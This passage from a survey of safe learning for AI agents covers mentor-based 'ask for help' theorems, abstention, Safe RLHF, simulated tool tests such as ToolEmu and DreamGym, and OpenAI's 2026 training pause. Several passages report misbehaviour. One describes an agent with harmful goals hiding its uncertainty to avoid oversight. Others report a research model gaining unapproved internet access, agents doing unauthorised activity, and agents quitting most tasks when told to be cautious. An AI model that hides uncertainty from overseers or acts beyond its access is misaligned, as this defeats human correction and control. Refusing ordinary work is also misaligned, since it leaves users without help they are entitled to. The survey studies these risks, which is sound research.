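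This works without anyone writing a program to detect $E$ or even knowing what $E$ is, although the agent's class of models must include programs that can detect it. The mentor only has to be someone who would never cause the disaster. Unlike the overseer in the Atari experiment, the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger in the agent's plans.

The guarantee requires extreme caution and an enormous amount of computation. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, the agent can ignore at most a hundred-millionth of its total belief and still have a 99 per cent guarantee. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the probability of the true model, but they don't have a practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models. The theorem also covers welcome events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unknown disaster may also avoid an unknown cure.

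### Why the chances are multiplied

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this reasoning about every possible world with a simpler test of how familiar a situation is. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. At each step $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet.

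The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these payoffs. If the agent has a 0.999 chance of safety at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. To raise that to 99 per cent, it needs a chance of about 0.99999 at each step.

Ordinary learning theory adds payoffs and requires only that the average loss per step shrink to zero. A car that crashed a thousand times in a million decisions could be well on its way to meeting that standard. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's overall chance of safety with the mentor's:

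$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, and $R_T$ is the regret after $T$ steps. The expected total regret, not just the average, must approach zero as $T$ grows. The version that Plaut and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025 compares the logarithms of the two products. This keeps the requirement meaningful even when the mentor is likely to fail eventually, because the plain difference between two tiny probabilities would always be small.

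The agent never observes the payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't know whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. All the agent's information about safety comes from the mentor's answers.

### Why a few questions are not always enough

To learn from those answers, the agent has to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

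$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

If the agent in situation $x$ does what the mentor would do in $x'$ rather than in $x$, its chance of staying safe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, the right response to a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a 3.1-millimetre one.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all the situations in advance.

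The proof divides a line of situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. With about 450,000 wrong guesses, each carrying an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

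### When questions can become rare

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, $d$. This is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions. The class of rules "brake if the car ahead is closer than $c$ metres" has a VC dimension of 1 because its rules can assign either action to any one distance, but none brakes at 20 metres and keeps going at 10.

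If $d$ is finite and the situations don't concentrate too heavily in small regions, Plaut and colleagues prove for two actions that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = O\Big(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\, T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}} \log T\Big)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_T] = O\Big(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\Big)\Big)$$

$Q_T$ is the number of questions, $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. A smaller σ allows the situations to be more concentrated. If $D$ stays bounded, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero as $T$ grows. The same holds when an adversary chooses the situations, provided the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to more than two actions.

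The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weights of policies that would have chosen differently. The rest of the time, it picks a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has recommended that policy's proposed action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Both limits are necessary. If any departure from the mentor's choice were certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to make no mistakes at all, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even with a simple class of policies.

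### Earning reward in a world with traps

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, because an agent that achieves nothing can avoid catastrophe easily. These agents act in worlds where some moves can't be undone. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this is difficult. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent with no other information can only guess which is which.

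Regret compares the agent with the mentor when both start in the same state and then follow separate trajectories. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent ends up in hell, the difference in their rewards adds to the agent's regret at every later step. Asymptotic optimality would not count this mistake, because no policy can do better once it is in hell.

The proof reuses the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe. Roughly, if the agent has a small extra chance $p$ of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor, it can lose at most one point of reward per step there, or $pT$ in expectation. The earlier result makes $p$ approach zero, so $pT$ grows more slowly than $T$. The paper proves that the regret and the number of questions both grow at most like

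$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the world and the class of policies. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare. Earlier results of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019), assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one.

This guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. With one dimension and ignoring the other factors, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to 10 per cent after 10,000 steps. With 32 dimensions, the number DROPJ uses to describe each picture, reaching 10 per cent takes $10^{66}$ steps. Real situations may vary in fewer than 32 ways. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues also expect that recordings made beforehand would reduce the number of questions, but they acknowledge that the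 algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### A safe mentor who is always available

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.999 chance of acting safely at each step, an agent that matches it has only a 37 per cent chance of acting safely for 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

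Like the overseer in HIRL, the mentor must respond before the agent acts, so the method doesn't suit fast machines such as race cars. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives. The theorems don't cover this delay. Plaut also accepts that asking for help becomes impractical when there are too many agents for each supervisor. He says people should not deploy high-stakes agents they can't at least partly supervise, though he expects commercial pressure to make some companies do it anyway.

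### Knowing when to ask

The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure exactly how far a new situation is from those it has asked about. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The distance must also reflect the danger. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would have to count as very different, even though they look almost the same.

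*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) began testing in practice whether agents can ask for help at the right time. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. In CoinRun, a video game used to study the problem, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers move the coin, the agent still avoids every obstacle, but it jumps over the coin and carries on to the right-hand wall.

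Plaut describes follow-up experiments by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which a mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two elaborate detectors, one based on an ensemble, did no better than asking in randomly chosen levels. The best methods were much simpler. In one, the agent asked when its most probable action had a low probability. In the other, it asked at random on each step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it played without finding the coin.

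This counts against the theorems' assumption, because the detectors missed a change that any person would notice. The random method also worked only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help might come too late. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those the detectors were designed for.

Detectors have been more useful for monitoring language models. MATS, a research and educational programme, summarises a 2026 benchmark by Dylan Feng that tests whether monitors can catch kinds of failure missing from their training data. Adding a detector of unfamiliar inputs to a safety classifier raised the share of failures caught by more than switching to a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. This is encouraging, but a better detector is still far from the perfect one in the theorem.

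An agent might also recognise an unfamiliar situation and choose not to ask for help. Plaut agrees that an agent with harmful goals would probably hide its uncertainty. He replies that asking for help is meant to be part of training, where designers would give the agent a reason to ask by making it uncertain about its own objective. This is a reasonable aim, but the theorems don't show how to achieve it, because their agents are built to follow the asking rule.

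### Learning when to do nothing

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. Abstaining always earns zero and teaches the agent nothing. Otherwise the agent commits, meaning it follows an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to earn a positive reward in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation.

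Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. If the average distance of situations from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret.

Caution provably isn't always enough. Suppose an agent with $L = 1$ faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000. In one world, committing always earns 1 point, so an agent that never commits loses 1,000 points. In another, committing even once loses 999 points. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart without committing, so it can't guarantee a small loss in both.

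Between these extremes, the algorithm sets a trusted region around the familiar situation, and this region is larger for longer tasks. The agent commits inside the region unless earlier results show that doing so is harmful, and abstains everywhere else. If the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero, although the number of steps needed again grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

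The method also requires abstaining to be safe in every situation, but a surgical robot can't simply stop halfway through an operation.

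## Language-model agents: imitated tools and learned costs

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that carry out its written commands. Unlike a surgical robot, an agent that answers email or edits files can usually stop safely halfway through a task. The greater danger is that actions it has already taken, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file, may be permanent. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these agents to complete tasks, and the agents make many mistakes during training.

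Language-model agents often have neither a programmed rule for computing the cost nor a simulator. No short program can decide whether an email is offensive or whether a customer really wanted a refund, and nobody has a hand-built simulator of every website and account an agent might use. Researchers instead learn the cost from people's judgements and use a language model to imitate the tools.

### Judging help and harm separately

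Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models with a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. A single choice can mix judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so a worker choosing between them must decide how much each quality counts.

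In Safe RLHF, workers answer the questions separately. They first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and it counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$ with the same preference formula that DROPJ uses. The safety data train a cost model $C$ by reducing the loss

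$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \log\sigma(s_1 C_1) - \log\sigma(s_2 C_2)$$

Here $C_1$ is the predicted cost of the more harmful answer, and $C_2$ is that of the other answer. The label $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term fits the ranking, and the other two push the predicted costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero.

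The last two terms matter because they set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. A budget needs that fixed point, and a ranking alone can't provide it. If both answers are safe and the model gives them costs of −1 and −3, adding 5 to each would leave the first term unchanged, since the difference is still 2, but would raise the sum of the other two from about 0.4 to 6.1.

Training then looks for the language model with the highest expected reward within a limit on expected cost:

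$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

Here θ is the model's weights, $x$ is a user's request, and $y$ is the model's answer. A larger $d$ makes the limit on cost stricter. A Lagrange multiplier balances reward against cost, as in Safety Gym. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require $C \le 0$ for every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead.

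A limit on average cost gives a weaker guarantee here than in Safety Gym, where the cost of a step is never below zero. Costs here can be negative, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one. If nine refusals cost −3 each and one dangerous answer costs 20, the average is −0.7, which meets the limit when $d$ is 0.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find requests it still handled badly, and added these to the training data. On a set of test requests, workers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. They also rated the final model more helpful.

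Workers agreed with one another on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 per cent of safety judgements when asked about each separately, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF.

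These results are from 2023, and later work has mostly changed how the limit is enforced. Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as it generates its answer.

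Harmful answers did little damage during Safe RLHF's training because they reached only the people paid to label them. Reading them could still harm these workers, and Dai and colleagues describe regular meetings to protect their mental health. But the method covered only single answers in a chat. An agent with tools takes many steps, and if a worker labels a bank transfer as harmful after the agent has made it, the label comes too late to prevent the harm. People can judge such actions safely only if the agent takes them in a setting where they can't do harm.

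### Tests with imaginary bank accounts

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a test environment for language-model agents. When the agent issues a command, a language model writes a plausible reply in place of the real tool, so a harmful command, such as one that empties an account, does no real damage. Another language model then reads the record and scores the agent's safety and helpfulness.

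*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes the emulator's 144 test cases, which cover 36 sets of tools and nine types of risk. The tools include bank accounts, health records, smart locks and traffic signals. In every case, the user means well but leaves out something important. The emulator is given the possible mistakes and sets up situations that make them likely, much like ReQueST's reward-minimising queries.

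Bonagiri and colleagues, who include Plaut, used ToolEmu to test a simple form of the caution discussed in the previous section. They told agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. For example, an agent asked to give Alice Smith access to a front door for a delivery should stop and ask if it isn't clear who she is. Both scores run from 0 to 3, and higher is better:

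| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks it quit (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0 |

Across 12 models, the instruction raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three-quarters of its tasks and remained almost as helpful, but its helpfulness was low to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The test cases were ambiguous by design, so the same instruction would probably reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work.

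HIRL's Blocker also has a counterpart here. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, added a second language model that criticises each action the agent proposes. This critic works from an abstract description of what the agent has done, because models recognise risks more easily in that form. The system reduced risky actions by 55.3 per cent. That reduction is useful, but nearly half of the risky actions were still carried out, whereas the Pong Blocker stopped every one.

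Tests with imitated tools can report false failures or miss real ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that 31.2 per cent of the failures ToolEmu reports aren't genuine. The same survey finds that tests in more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic tests of similar risks. A good score with imitated tools is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe with real ones.

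Recordings of real tool use can make imitated tools more accurate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), models replay the last turn of real conversations with a simulator in place of the tools. The simulator can look up the tools' replies in the original conversation and search a database of replies from other conversations. Another model, shown a real and a simulated version of the same turn, had difficulty telling them apart. Predictions of a model's behavior after release were least accurate where the simulated setting matched real use poorly.

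### Training on synthetic experience

The case for imitating tools is stronger in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning can take many thousands of runs and testing takes a few hundred. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent could delete an item on a real website and that most such environments can't be reliably reset. Their system, DreamGym, trains agents entirely on synthetic experience.

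DreamGym's simulator is a language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns from recorded trajectories that another language model has annotated with an explanation of why each action led to the next state. While the agent trains, the simulator receives the agent's action, the task, the history so far and a few similar recorded steps. It reasons about the consequences in writing, then describes the next state and gives a reward. The state is a short text, such as a list of the products and buttons on a page, so the simulator doesn't have to reproduce the page's full code.

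The same model invents new tasks by varying existing ones. It chooses tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, which it measures by the variance of the rewards over $n$ attempts:

$$\mathcal{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

If the agent succeeds in four of eight attempts, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible. With one success in eight it is 0.11, and with none it is 0, as for an impossible task, from which the agent learns nothing.

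Chen and colleagues tested the method on WebShop, an imitation online shop, ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebArena, a set of realistic websites. The results below are for an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Training | Real steps during reinforcement learning | WebShop success (per cent) | ALFWorld success (per cent) | WebArena success (per cent) |
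|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then the test environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

In the first two environments, training on synthetic experience worked almost as well as training on 80,000 real steps, and adding a few thousand real steps to the synthetic experience gave better results than either kind of training alone. The method was less successful with some other agents. One based on Qwen 2.5 7B reached 71.0 per cent on ALFWorld with DreamGym and 79.8 per cent with real steps. Chen and colleagues write that success rates on WebArena exceeded 30 per cent, but their table lists rates between 9.1 and 14.5 per cent. Those rates are still higher than the 4.8 to 7.3 per cent that agents achieved by training on the websites themselves.

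The zero in the table excludes the recordings used to train the simulator, as do the counts for ReQueST and DROPJ. Excluding them is more reasonable here because public collections of recorded web tasks already exist, and 10,000 recorded steps were enough to reach a success rate above 50 per cent on WebShop.

DreamGym gives an agent a reward of 1 at the end if it completes its task and 0 otherwise, regardless of what else it does. An agent that deleted a customer's address while placing the right order would still receive a reward of 1. A learned cost like the one in Safe RLHF could penalise the deletion, but only if the simulator recorded it.

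### How often the imitation is wrong

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in seven leading language models, using 400 problems from 167 small software environments, such as a system that manages investment funds. Each problem contained all the stored data, one command and the code that carries it out. The model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data, and the researchers checked the predictions by running the code.

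The models predicted the resulting data correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time when a command changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time when it changed something. The best of the seven models correctly predicted the results of 72 per cent of commands that made a single change, but none managed more than 4 per cent of those that made five. If errors were independent, a simulator with 23 per cent accuracy on commands that change data would get three of them in a row right about once in 80 attempts.

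The test is strict in some ways. A prediction counts as wrong if it misses any detail, including the time the program ran, which no model could predict. The models also answered without their extended reasoning modes, while DreamGym's simulator reasons before each prediction. But the models were given the tool's code and complete data, which a simulator of someone else's website would not have.

The errors are also hard to notice. When four of the models failed on commands that made at least three changes, they got the data wrong but still gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 per cent of cases. Suppose an agent issues a refund, and the simulator correctly replies that the refund has gone through but leaves the customer's balance unchanged. The agent checks the balance, issues the refund again and completes the task, so it learns to issue refunds twice.

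Liu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model for this task. It predicted the resulting data correctly in 45.3 per cent of all problems, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven, but it too was nearly always wrong when a command made five or more changes.

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent can learn from experience that isn't perfectly realistic, as long as it is varied and actions have sensible consequences. Their success rates support this for completing tasks, but the argument is weaker for safety. Liu and colleagues found that models regularly leave out a command's side effects, which often cause the harm. A simulator that omits them can make a destructive command look harmless, much as Seo and colleagues' simulated car jumped to safety instead of entering the forbidden area.

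Hand-written test software can fail just as quietly. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated test environment, in which an agent searched a database. If the agent misspelled a field name, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned every record. If the agent phrased a search in a way the sandbox didn't recognise, it got an empty list, as if there were no matches. The most misleading fault was that the sandbox ordered the records so that a broad search always returned the 50 that best complied with the agent's instructions. The agent could therefore never reach the records it was supposed to leave alone. No test failed because of this, and the researchers found it only when they looked for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. They threw out 51 runs in all.

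### OpenAI's pause in 2026

A training environment can also cause harm if it is connected to the outside world. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, and resumed training on October 1. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company eventually aims for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though it concedes that AI models are hard to analyse as rigorously as systems in those industries.

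OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them a stored version of the web instead, according to Kitson (2026), *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that issues one command a second could still issue 35 commands in that time, so this control limits the damage from an accident but can't replace isolation from the internet.

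An agent using the stored web reads saved pages rather than pages generated by a simulator, as in DreamGym. Because the stored web contains only what somebody saved, it presumably can't show how a shop would respond to an order that nobody has placed. For that, a team still needs a working copy of the shop's software or an imitation of it.

### What a team can copy and reset

Software agents are in one respect much easier to train safely than robots. A team can copy a database, let the agent delete all of it, and restore the original in seconds. The copy runs the same code as the real system, so there is no gap between simulator and reality like the one SPiDR had to allow for, and the agent can practise in thousands of copies at once. A team that owns all the software a task needs has a better simulator than any roboticist, and using a language model to imitate that software mainly saves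 money.

A team loses this advantage when its agent's actions affect other people or their systems. It can restore its own files, but it can't make a customer forget an insulting message or copy another company's payment system. KSL reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. People are also hard to simulate, and even the best simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were more cooperative than real ones.

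Software agents have another advantage in that their irreversible actions are fairly easy to tell from their reversible ones. Many of the irreversible actions go through a few recognisable commands, such as those that send, pay or publish, whereas a driver can't list in advance which turns of the wheel will be irreversible. A short program can hold back these commands until a person approves them, although it can't judge whether the message or payment is right. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) recommends human approval for actions that could have serious consequences in the last of three stages of testing. Researchers would first add faulty tools and uncertainty to a simulator, then move to isolated copies of real applications, and finally let the agent do limited real work under supervision.

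Approval has the same weakness as the oversight in HIRL, because it depends on the person's attention. But if an agent reads a hundred pages for every message it sends, the supervisor has to judge only about one action in a hundred and can take as long as necessary over each one.
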